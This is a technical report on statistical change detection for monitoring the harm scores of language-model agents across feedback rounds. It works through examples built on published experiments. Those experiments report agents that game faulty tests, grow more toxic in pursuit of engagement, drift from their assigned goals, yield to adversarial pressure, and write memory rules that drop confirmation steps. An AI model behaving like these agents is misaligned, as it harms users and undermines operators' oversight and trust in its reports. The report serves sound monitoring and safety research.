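# Statistical drift detection for side-effect scores of language-model agents across feedback rounds

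## Feedback rounds, side effects and what counts as drift

Statistical drift detection methods track a number over time and raise an alarm when its distribution has moved from where it started. Engineers first used them in factories to detect that a machine had slipped out of adjustment before it spoiled much of its output. Here the number is a harm rating for a language-model agent. Such an agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) chooses actions, takes them through software tools or by publishing what it writes, and reads the results.

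A language-model agent often works in feedback rounds, in which it acts, receives feedback and uses that feedback in its next attempt. The feedback concerns the agent's goal, which doesn't cover everything that matters. For example, an agent told to win engagement for its posts gets credit for likes and replies, and the goal does not penalize it for using insults to draw replies. A side effect is harm that an agent causes while pursuing its goal and that the goal does not measure. Side effects can grow a little each round while every output looks much like the last one. The statistical problem is to detect this growth early without raising alarms on agents that have not changed.

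### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn input text into output text, and an agent in use normally runs with those weights frozen. Its behaviour can change all the same, because the output depends on everything the model reads. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the behaviour of such a system as

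$$\pi_p(y \mid x) = q_0(y \mid p, x),$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ the output, $q_0$ the frozen model and $p$ the text that surrounds the task: instructions, examples, notes from earlier attempts. Replace the starting text $p_0$ with a text that contains feedback, and the probabilities of the outputs shift although $q_0$ is the same function as before. The length of the edit is a poor guide to the size of the shift. A one-line instruction can change behaviour a good deal, Wahi notes, and a long addition hardly at all.

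Feedback can also act through selection, when a system generates several candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. This again changes the outputs that reach the public without changing the model.

How long feedback lasts depends on where the agent keeps it. Feedback in the context, the text that the model can read at once, disappears when the run ends. Many agents also have a memory, a store of past episodes outside the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such a store can go wrong. The agent saves interactions that earned high feedback, then retrieves those that resemble the current task and uses them to guide new decisions. Because the agent selects episodes by rating, it saves a harmful episode that was rated highly just as it would a good one. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found an example in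 a simulated customer-service agent. The agent received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and from then on its decisions followed a rule of thumb that linked refunds with high ratings.

### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking is the exploitation of a flawed measure of success: the score rises and the purpose behind it goes unserved. When this happens through the feedback loop alone, with no change of weights, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, credit a 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues with identifying it, and give a formal definition. Let $u$ be the user's instruction and $\tau_t$ the agent's trajectory up to step $t$, meaning its actions and what it observed after each. People could rate that trajectory for helpfulness, $R_h$, and for safety, $R_s$. In-context reward hacking has occurred by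 step $t$ if

$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1).$$

Under this definition, drift occurs when helpfulness has gone up since the first step and safety has gone down. But ratings fluctuate, so even in a run whose safety has no trend, the safety rating at a later step will fall below the first one about half the time. A monitor therefore has to compare distributions of ratings rather than two single values.

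Papers use the term differently. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, a paper on training models to write code over several turns, use it for cases where a model exploits vague or noisy textual feedback. In their example, a model writes a correct program, receives a faulty test case as feedback, and rewrites the program so that it passes the faulty test but fails most of the sound ones. This harms the task itself rather than anything outside it. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses the term only for loops in which one model both writes and judges. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, include both cases where an evaluator's score rises while quality falls and cases where a loosely stated goal leads to side effects. The definition by Wan and colleagues is the useful one for monitoring side effects, because they rate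 safety separately from success.

### From an interaction to a score

A side-effect score is a number that rates how harmful one output is. It usually comes from a classifier or a second language model acting as judge. Wan and colleagues scored tweets with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, and had GPT-4 judge whether agents working with simulated tools had behaved unsafely. Some settings don't need a judge. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted files with illicit solutions in text games, so that opening one automatically set a flag. This works only where the designer can list the misdeeds in advance, which is rarely possible with posts on a social network.

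*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) divides each completed interaction into three parts. The model reads a prompt $P_t$, including any context, and produces a response $R_t$. A user, a tool or the environment may then supply feedback, $U_t$. Together the three parts form the observation $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$. The history $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ is the information available before interaction $t$, and the prompt may depend on it. The response is drawn at random according to a rule $Q_t$, which gives the probability of each possible response based on the current prompt and the history.

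The monitor computes one score from each interaction, $S_t = \phi_t(X_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1})$, where $\phi_t$ is the scoring rule. The sequence of scores from one agent is a stream.

The scores in a stream are not independent. The feedback $U_1$ enters the prompt $P_2$, so a post that did well shapes the next one. Many statistical guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information, but Xie considers this assumption hard to justify for deployed language models. If an agent is frozen, with the same weights, sampling settings and tools throughout, $Q_t$ can be one fixed function in every round, and the agent drifts only because the history that goes into the function changes. An agent's normal behaviour therefore has to be defined by the state of its context rather than by the model's version number.

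Round zero is the agent's behaviour before any feedback has entered its context or memory. An operator can sample it repeatedly by restarting the agent with an empty memory. This makes it a natural source for the baseline, the score distribution that a monitor treats as normal. An operator sets a fixed baseline once and re-estimates a moving baseline from recent rounds. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) writes the two as reference windows, with $\{1,\dots,T_0\}$ for the fixed baseline at every later time and $\{t-w,\dots,t-1\}$ for the moving one. A moving baseline suits an agent that has good reasons to change, but it can also absorb a gradual increase in harm, which the monitor may then miss.

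### A rising rate that no single post reveals

The example here and in the later calculations is an agent that writes 20 posts a round to win engagement. At round zero, 2% of its posts are mildly harmful, such as a sneer or an unfair generalisation. Later the rate reaches 6%. These numbers are illustrative, though Wan and colleagues did measure rising toxicity in agents with a very similar task. A classifier scores each post 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and for now we assume it makes no mistakes.

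An ordinary safety filter scores each output separately and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the sneers score 0.4 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 blocks none of them, either at round zero or after they have become three times as frequent. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 blocks all of them at both stages. The individual posts look the same throughout, but the average number of harmful posts has risen from two in five rounds to six in five rounds. A filter that keeps no record of earlier posts cannot detect that increase.

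The same thing happens with continuous scores. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), an overview of the statistical theory, gives an example with normally distributed data. The mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500, while the standard deviation stays at 1. A threshold at 2 would flag about 2.3% of the samples before the change and 2.9% after.

Wan and colleagues go further and call output filtering largely ineffective against in-context reward hacking. Their results support this more strongly for GPT-4 than for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. In one defence they tested, the model checked each of its outputs for harm and rewrote the bad ones. The share of runs in which toxicity tended to rise fell from 76% to 74% with GPT-4 and from 85% to 58% with Llama. Rewriting mild cases can evidently slow the rise in some models, but the operator still gets no sign from it that a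 rise is under way.

### Change-points, false alarms and delay

In the simplest model that Xie gives, scores follow one distribution $F_0$ before an unknown time $\kappa$ and another, $F_1$, after it. That time is the change-point. Drift is a lasting change in the distribution, whether it comes in one step or gradually, so a single bad round that passes does not count. The monitor computes a statistic $W_t$ from all the scores so far and raises an alarm at the first moment when it exceeds a limit $b$:

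$$T = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(S_1,\dots,S_t) > b\}.$$

The limit applies to accumulated evidence, unlike in a filter. The best-known choice of $W_t$ is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up evidence of change and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative.

A false alarm is an alarm on a stream that has not changed. Many detectors will produce one if they run long enough, so the usual measure is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) writes it as $\mathbb{E}_\infty(T)$, where the subscript means that the change never happens. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) explains that some statisticians prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm instead, which often delays true alarms.

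The detection delay is the number of observations between the change-point and the alarm. It varies from run to run, so theorists work with averages. The conditional average delay leaves out runs in which the detector had already stopped before the change. The statistician Gary Lorden's stricter criterion takes the worst case over all change-points and all possible observations before them. For a given detector, a higher limit $b$ means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* gives an example in which a detector raised an alarm 60 samples after the change, and an attempt to shorten the delay produced a false alarm at sample 112. Such figures are comparable only in the same units. For the posting agent, a delay of 40 posts is two rounds.

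### Jump, ramp and plateau

A model with one distribution before $\kappa$ and one after it describes a sudden jump. Harm can also climb steadily, or climb and then level off. For the posting agent, with $p_t$ as the harm rate in round $t$ and 2% as the rate before $\kappa$, the three shapes from $\kappa$ onward are

- jump: $p_t = 6\%$;
- steady ramp: $p_t = 2\% + v\,(t-\kappa)$;
- ramp that levels off: $p_t = 6\% - 4\%\cdot\lambda^{\,t-\kappa}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

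At $v = 0.2$ percentage points a round, the steady ramp takes 20 rounds to reach 6%. The ramp must eventually end because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

Research on data streams uses a slightly different division. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates incremental drift, where a single distribution shifts little by little, from gradual drift, where observations alternate between an old and a new distribution and the new one takes over along an S-shaped curve. The two look different in graded scores but not in harmful-or-not flags, because mixing posts that have a 2% harmful rate with posts that have a 6% rate produces a stream with a rate in between.

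Agents have shown something like both sudden jumps and gradual drift, but the evidence is thin. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, and its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. They tested it on ten queries every ten rounds, so a decline spread over eight or nine rounds would have looked the same as a jump. When they retrained a model's weights on data it had generated, safety declined gradually. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten word games in a row with full memory of earlier games, 20 times each. Within each run, cheating typically jumped, starting after several games and then almost always recurring. Because the jumps came at different games, an average over many runs would rise smoothly. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that any individual agent drifts smoothly.

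Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Drift No More?* that drift can level off. At each turn of a conversation, they compared a model's word probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, told to keep to the original goal. They measured the difference by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation that separates one distribution from another. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing. High values tended to be followed by falls, which they interpreted as a restoring force, but pure noise around a constant mean produces the same pattern. Their conversations were short, with only eight turns in the rewriting task, and no engagement score rewarded the models for drifting, so the results don't show whether harm would level off in an agent under that kind of pressure.

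A ramp also makes detection delay ambiguous, because the change has a beginning and an end. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) reports a separate delay for each. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) accept an alarm as correct anywhere between the start of the drift and a set allowance after its end. That rule is reasonable for deciding when to retrain a forecasting model, but lenient for detecting harm. On the 20-round ramp, it would accept an alarm in the last round, when the agent had already published 400 posts, about eight more of them harmful than at the old rate. For side effects, the delay should be measured from the onset, when the rate first rises above 2%.

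## Experiments that measure harm from round to round

A detector works best when its designers know what shape of change to expect, which they can learn only from experiments that score the same agent repeatedly. Few such experiments exist. Several studies measure harm only once before and once after the feedback rounds, which shows that harm rose but not how it changed between those two points. Others score every round but measure something close to a side effect, such as compliance with a harmful request or loss of the original goal.

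### Agents that work for an audience

The posting agents of Wan and colleagues come closest to the example of the agent with 20 posts a round. Each one rewrote a tweet over several rounds to win more engagement. To see whether toxicity rose over a run, Wan and colleagues calculated Kendall's coefficient, which compares every pair of rounds. If the later tweet is more toxic in $C$ pairs and less toxic in $D$ pairs, then over $n$ rounds, ignoring ties,

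$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A positive value means that toxicity tended to rise. With no trend, about half of all runs would have positive values. The share was 55% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Qwen2.5-72B, below the 76% and 85% already given for GPT-4 and Llama. Although the GPT-3.5 share is only slightly above half, a t-test of the trend gave p = 0.004. That can happen when the increases are more consistent within runs than the decreases.

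The coefficient records the direction of change but not its size. A run that rises from 0.10 to 0.12 in small steps gets the same value as one that rises from 0.10 to 0.60. The coefficient therefore shows that toxicity rose more often than it fell in these models, all from 2024 or earlier, but not how fast it rose or whether it levelled off.

Wan and colleagues also made agents compete. After each round they showed every agent the most engaging tweet from the whole group, and the agents used it to write their next tweets. With GPT-4, harm scores rose in 69% of runs, somewhat less often than when agents worked alone. With GPT-3.5, they rose in exactly 50% of runs, a null result (p = 0.21).

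Retraining on audience feedback differs in that it changes the model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for harmful content.

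Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The increases were large relative to the starting rates but small in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts went up by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% under one training method. At those rates, an agent making 20 pitches a round would go from about one misleading pitch every five or six rounds to one every three or four. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts became more popular. Pressure for engagement evidently doesn't increase every kind of harm in every model.

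El and Zou measured harm only before and after training, so their results don't show how it changed in between. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tracked models during retraining in small grid-based games. The games had two scores, a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that counts safety. Training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the reward reliably raised it, but did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it.

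Retraining is easier to monitor because the operator knows when the new weights went into use and can compare scores from before and after that date. When only the context changes, there is no such date, so the operator has to estimate the change-point from the scores.

### A steep fall in the first few responses

The longest series of scores comes from conversations in which a user keeps pressing for something harmful. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models with two objectives, one on specialised medical advice and one on weapon construction. A second copy of each model played the user. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every response safe or unsafe.

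They counted depth in messages, with the opening request at depth 0 and the assistant's responses at odd depths. Depth 11 is therefore the sixth response and depth 101 the 51st. For the short conversations they generated two continuations at every message, which gives $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ paths, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For the long ones they ran 2,500 separate conversations for each model and objective. These are the shares of safe responses, in per cent:

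| Model | Objective | 1st response | 6th response | 51st response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The safe share fell in all six cases, starting at the second or third response, and did not recover. On average, it dropped by about 9 percentage points per response up to the sixth, and by 0.4 points per response after that.

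A more aggressive user doesn't seem to explain the fall. Llama Guard rated a growing share of the user's messages as safe, and after depth 30 to 40 that share was about half or more for much of the conversation. Meanwhile, the assistant's responses kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. They also point out that a harmless-looking follow-up question can still serve the harmful objective, and that a classifier may rate responses differently as the conversation around them grows more hostile.

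As in the word games of Roth and colleagues, the smooth average could hide a sudden jump in each conversation. Suppose every conversation has the same probability of turning unsafe at each response and, once unsafe, stays unsafe. The average safe share would fall from 96% to 49% in five responses if that probability were about 12.5%. At that rate, only about 0.1% of the 51st responses would be safe, but the measured average is 30%. So either some conversations stay safe much longer than others, or some return to safe answers after an unsafe one. The published averages fit both explanations, but a monitor would need to distinguish them because a conversation that recovers has not drifted lastingly.

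In these conversations, unlike with the posting agent, the user wants the harm and applies pressure deliberately, so the harm isn't a side effect. The speed of the fall is therefore probably a poor guide to agents under ordinary feedback. The early start and the slowing may still carry over, because the suggested cause, a context that fills up with the model's own concessions, doesn't require a hostile user.

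### Misleading feedback, round by round

Chen and colleagues report complete round-by-round curves for agents that receive bad feedback. They took 184 programming problems, each with four visible tests, and swapped the expected outputs of two of the tests so that no correct program could pass all four. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and tried again. The score was the share of programs that passed a set of hidden, correct tests. This score measures correctness rather than side effects, but the feedback loop is the same, and round 0 precedes any feedback. Each figure is a percentage of 2,944 runs, so its sampling error is below one percentage point.

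| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 78.1 |

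The two small models lost four to five points in a single jump in the first round, then stayed roughly flat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost eight points in the first round and another nine over the next seven rounds, about 1.3 points per round. Its results kept improving on the same kind of problem when the tests were sound, so the bad feedback, rather than the repetition, caused the decline.

GPT-5 alternated, changing its program to satisfy a wrong test and then often changing it back when a correct test appeared. Its scores in the even rounds declined slowly from 82.4% to 78.1%, while its scores in the odd rounds rose slowly from 71.4% to 75.0%. A monitor that scores only every second round to save money could therefore report either trend for the same agent.

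Chen and colleagues also retrained the small models. Training Qwen3 8B on ordinary feedback made it better at programming but also more prone to follow wrong tests. The number of rounds in which it rewrote a program to fit a wrong test rose from 229 to 855. When they added examples with wrong tests to the training, that number fell to 85, and the model improved under misleading feedback, from 47.7% at round 0 to 51.8% at round 3 and 50.5% at round 8. R1-Distill 8B was given the same training, which covered at most three rounds. It also improved at first, but was below its starting level from round 5 on, which a test that stopped at round 4 would not have shown.

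### Drift that does not start, and drift that agents inherit

Goal drift is an agent's departure from the goal in its original instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent traded shares for 30 steps, with orders either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It also received news reports and emails from its colleagues that favoured the other goal, but no orders to change. The score, from 0 to 1, compared the agent's spending with its spending in a run without this pressure. They tested four models, with 20 seeds each.

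When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the agents that this was their only goal removed nearly all of the drift. The drift returned when an agent first had to pursue the opposite goal and then switch back, and it grew with the length of that first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although it was slightly too slow to sell the old ones in the hardest settings.

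Their score is cumulative, so a sudden change in behavior looks gradual. If an agent with the same budget at every step behaves perfectly for ten steps and then switches entirely to the wrong goal, its score is 0.5 at step 20 and 0.67 at step 30. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, replaced the cumulative score with one for the agent's holdings at each moment.

With this score and more explicit instructions, they tested newer models over 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted, but seven other configurations did not, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They ran each configuration with only ten seeds. If an agent drifts in none of ten runs, its true chance of drifting could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. For the 240 clean runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1%.

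The results were different when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the original goal. In a harder version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Many of the other models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they already held. All the models in the first test inherited the same run, so the results show that drift can be inherited but are weaker evidence of how often this happens.

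Arike and colleagues had already looked for a cause of drift by replacing the agent's earlier actions with one meaningless message of equal length. Drift mostly disappeared. When they kept the conversation's structure but filled the agent's turns with nonsense, drift grew with the number of those turns. This suggests that models copying the pattern of their own past behaviour matters more than the length of the context, though most of the correlations behind this interpretation were not statistically significant.

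Memory gives an agent a way to inherit from itself. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, ran everyday conversations of 24 turns with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps notes in files and reads them again in later sessions. No one attacked the system. Yet the assistant sometimes turned a passing remark into a standing rule, for instance that it no longer needed to ask for confirmation. Xu and colleagues scored the edits to each file $i$ from 0 to 3 on three counts: loosened authorisation ($A_i$), wider use of tools ($T_i$) and unchecked autonomy ($U_i$). The total was

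$$HS = \sum_i W_i\,\frac{A_i + T_i + U_i}{3},$$

where the weight $W_i$ is 3 for core files such as the main memory and 1 for minor ones.

The average score after a routine conversation was 3.9 for Grok 4.20, 4.5 for Kimi K2.5, 5.5 for GPT-5.4 and 6.7 for MiniMax M2.7. For comparison, a single edit to the main memory file with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gives a total of 5. Conversations with one planted malicious message scored about the same, and for Kimi K2.5, two of the four kinds scored lower than the routine ones. Scores are probably lower in ordinary use, because several of the scripted conversations followed patterns likely to raise them, including one that weakens confirmation step by step. Fifty conversations built from real users' chats did score lower, though still well above zero. In a check on 40 edits, the score flagged 87% of those that most human annotators considered risky, but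 also many that they considered minor.

Xu and colleagues took the score once per conversation and then reset the files, so their main results don't show how it changes over time either. The formula applies to any change in the files, so an operator could compute the score after every turn. The score measures what the assistant has written down, not what it later does. A second model that checked each edit and reversed the risky ones brought the average score close to zero, but it also reversed around half or more of the harmless edits.

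### A median onset of 73 interactions

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows, modelling groups of agents with characteristics attributed to GPT-4 and Claude models. Rath reports that detectable drift emerged after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. Rath did not observe this drift in actual agents.

Rath's abstract clearly labels the work as simulation and theory, but the discussion of limitations mentions data from enterprise applications in financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months. A reader who starts there could easily mistake the results for field data. Rath also reports p-values below 0.001 for the losses in performance, but these show only that two groups of simulated runs differ.

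The onset of drift depends heavily on the threshold. Rath's Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures of consistency into a number between 0 and 1. Drift counts as detectable when the index is below 0.85, but the formal detection rule requires it to stay below 0.75 for three windows in a row, and the classification of drift types requires it to stay below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions. In the simulation, the index initially falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions. At that rate, starting from the untreated comparison group's level of 0.94, it would pass 0.85 after 56 interactions, 0.75 after 119 and 0.70 after 150. The rate of decline follows from how Rath built the simulation.

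Rath's index measures change in behavior, not harm, so an agent that insulted people consistently from the first day would count as stable, and one that gradually became more polite could count as drifting. The simulated decline also speeds up, reaching 0.19 per 50 interactions between the 300th and the 400th, whereas the decline measured in long conversations slows down. Rath's figures can serve as one scenario for testing a detector, but they should not determine when drift is expected to begin.

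### Shapes to build for

The best-supported pattern is a large change in the first few rounds followed by a slower one. It appears in the long conversations and in Claude's programming results, while the small models show the early change without the later decline. The early change makes the choice of baseline important. Rath's monitor estimates normal behaviour from the first 20 interactions. In the conversations of Salmani and Lewis, interpolating linearly between the measured points, such a baseline would put the normal share of safe responses at about 54% instead of 96%, so the monitor would count most of the harm as normal. Taking the baseline from repeated restarts at round zero avoids this.

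A detector should also handle a single lasting jump at an unpredictable round. When Menon and colleagues reversed an agent's goal midway, the agent nearly always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. Çağatan and Zhao show a game in which GPT-5 mini, with frozen weights, began moving back and forth between two squares to collect reward after step 36 of 50. Inheriting notes or taking over from another agent would plausibly cause such a jump too, and the operator can at least log when those events happen.

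Slow, steady escalation has the least evidence. In their late phases, the measured curves rose by 0.4 percentage points per response and 1.3 points per round. Both rates are faster than the 0.2 points per round in the earlier ramp example, though the late phases started near 50% and the example started at 2%. No experiment here tracked a rare side effect over enough rounds to show a ramp that slow, if one exists, but a detector should still be able to catch one.

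Because of GPT-5's alternation, operators need a score from every round and averages over an even number of rounds. If most current agents don't drift under ordinary pressure, as the null results suggest, most streams an operator watches will contain no change, and even a low false-alarm rate can then produce more false alarms than true ones.

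## Theory for one agent: control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. The classical charts differ mainly in how much weight they give to earlier observations.

### Charts with little memory

The chart that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories in the 1920s uses only the latest observation. Applied to single posts, a Shewhart chart is the same as an output filter. It becomes more useful when it tracks the number of harmful posts in each round, $X_t$, and raises an alarm when $X_t$ reaches a limit $c$. If an unchanged agent reaches the limit with probability $p$ in each round, independently of the other rounds, the average run length is $1/p$.

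For an agent with 20 posts a round and a 2% harm rate, 0.7% of rounds contain three or more harmful posts, so a limit of three gives an ARL of 141 rounds. Only 0.06% of rounds contain four or more, so a limit of four gives an ARL of about 1,670 rounds. An operator who wants an average of at least 500 rounds (10,000 posts) between false alarms must therefore set the limit at four. If the harm rate jumps to 6%, only 2.9% of rounds reach that limit, and the alarm takes 35 rounds on average. A long series of rounds with two or three harmful posts each would never trigger it.

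The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) smooths the scores instead:

$$Z_t = (1-r)\,Z_{t-1} + r\,s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the latest score and $r$, between 0 and 1, is its weight. With $r = 0.1$, a round from ten rounds ago counts 35% as much as the latest one. At the 2% rate, the share of harmful posts in a single round has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, and smoothing cuts this to 0.7 points. A rise of four points then stands out clearly. The price is inertia, since the smoothed rate needs about seven rounds to cover half the distance to its new level. A smaller $r$ suits small shifts and a larger one suits big shifts, so the designer has to guess the size of the change in advance. The ARL has no simple formula either, and operators usually find the limit by simulation.

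### Adding up the evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM in 1954. If scores have distribution $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ after it, the statistic is

$$W_t = \max\left\{0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(s_t)}{f_0(s_t)}\right\}, \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and the alarm comes when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$. The logarithm is positive when the score is more likely under $f_1$ and negative when it is more likely under $f_0$. For the posting agent, a harmful post adds $\log(0.06/0.02) = 1.099$, and a harmless one subtracts 0.042, because $\log(0.94/0.98) = -0.042$. It takes about 26 harmless posts to cancel one harmful post. At the old rate a harmful post comes once in 50, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate one comes in every 17 or so, and the sum climbs.

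The reset keeps a long harmless history from driving the sum far below zero, which would delay the detection of later harm. It also makes $W_t$ equal to the largest sum over all possible starting points up to now, so the operator doesn't have to guess when the change happened.

Data-stream monitoring software often offers a Page-Hinkley test. The test adds up $s_t - \mu_0 - K$ over time, where $\mu_0$ is the mean under normal conditions and $K$ is an allowance, typically half the shift the operator wants to catch. It raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest value so far. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, point out that the test is mathematically the same as a CUSUM with a reset at zero. In practice, the two differ in the baseline. Quality engineers set $\mu_0$ to a target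 or estimate it from a preliminary sample, whereas data-stream researchers mostly use the average of all observations so far.

### How short the delay can be

Lorden proved that when the ARL is large, no detector's worst-case average delay can be much shorter than

$$\frac{\log \mathrm{ARL}}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average evidence per post after the change. George Moustakides later proved that the CUSUM is the best possible detector by Lorden's criterion. If its threshold gives an ARL of exactly $\gamma$, no other detector with an ARL of at least $\gamma$ has a shorter worst-case delay. The proof requires independent observations and exact knowledge of $f_0$ and $f_1$. A simple guarantee covers the threshold, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* explains: the ARL is at least $e^b$.

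For the posting agent, the divergence is

$$0.06 \times 1.099 - 0.94 \times 0.042 = 0.0267 \text{ per post}.$$

An ARL of 10,000 posts requires $b = \log 10{,}000 = 9.21$. Dividing 9.21 by 0.0267 gives a delay of about 344 posts, or 17 rounds. In that time the agent publishes about 21 harmful posts, 14 more than at the old rate.

The division ignores how far the last step usually carries the sum past the threshold. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a bound that includes this overshoot. If a sum rises by $d$ per step on average and by at most $B$ in any step, it needs at most $(b+B)/d$ steps on average to reach $b$. For the posting agent, the bound is 385 posts, or 19 rounds.

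The guarantee of $e^b$ is safe but very cautious. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, use an example with normally distributed data and a shift of one standard deviation, where a threshold of 2.84 gives an ARL of 100. The guarantee promises only 17. The gap is wider when each observation carries little evidence. For the posting agent, the statistician Abraham Wald's identities for random walks, applied to the stretches between resets, give the sharper bound

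$$\mathrm{ARL} \ge \frac{e^b - b - 2.1}{0.0189},$$

where 0.0189 is the average amount by which a post lowers the sum before the change, if resets are left aside. At $b = 9.21$ the ARL is thus above 500,000 posts, and $b = 5.3$ is already enough for 10,000. With that threshold the delay falls to about 200 posts, or ten rounds.

This delay is shorter than Lorden's formula gives for an ARL of 10,000, but it doesn't contradict his bound, which applies in the limit of very large ARLs, where a fixed reduction in delay is negligible relative to the total. The formula does predict well how much the delay grows as the ARL increases. For the posting agent, each tenfold increase in the ARL adds $\log 10 / 0.0267 = 86$ posts to the delay, a little over four rounds.

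### Sums instead of maxima

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure uses the same likelihood ratios but adds up the evidence for all possible starting points, where the CUSUM keeps only the strongest. Its recursion is

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\frac{f_1(s_t)}{f_0(s_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

Because $R_t$ is not a logarithm, a threshold of $A$ guarantees an ARL of at least $A$. This guarantee is much tighter than the CUSUM's. In the posting example, an alarm can come only on a harmful post, which triples the total, so a threshold of 10,000 gives an ARL between 10,000 and about 30,000 posts.

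Which procedure is faster depends on when the change comes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* compares them in a simulation with a shift of half a standard deviation and an ARL of 1,000 for each. The CUSUM had the shorter delay when the change came at the start, and Shiryaev-Roberts when it came later. The experiments with agents mostly show large changes in the first few rounds, which favours the CUSUM, but only if the operator can simulate unchanged agents to tune its threshold. With the guaranteed thresholds, Shiryaev-Roberts never raises its alarm later than the CUSUM, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term.

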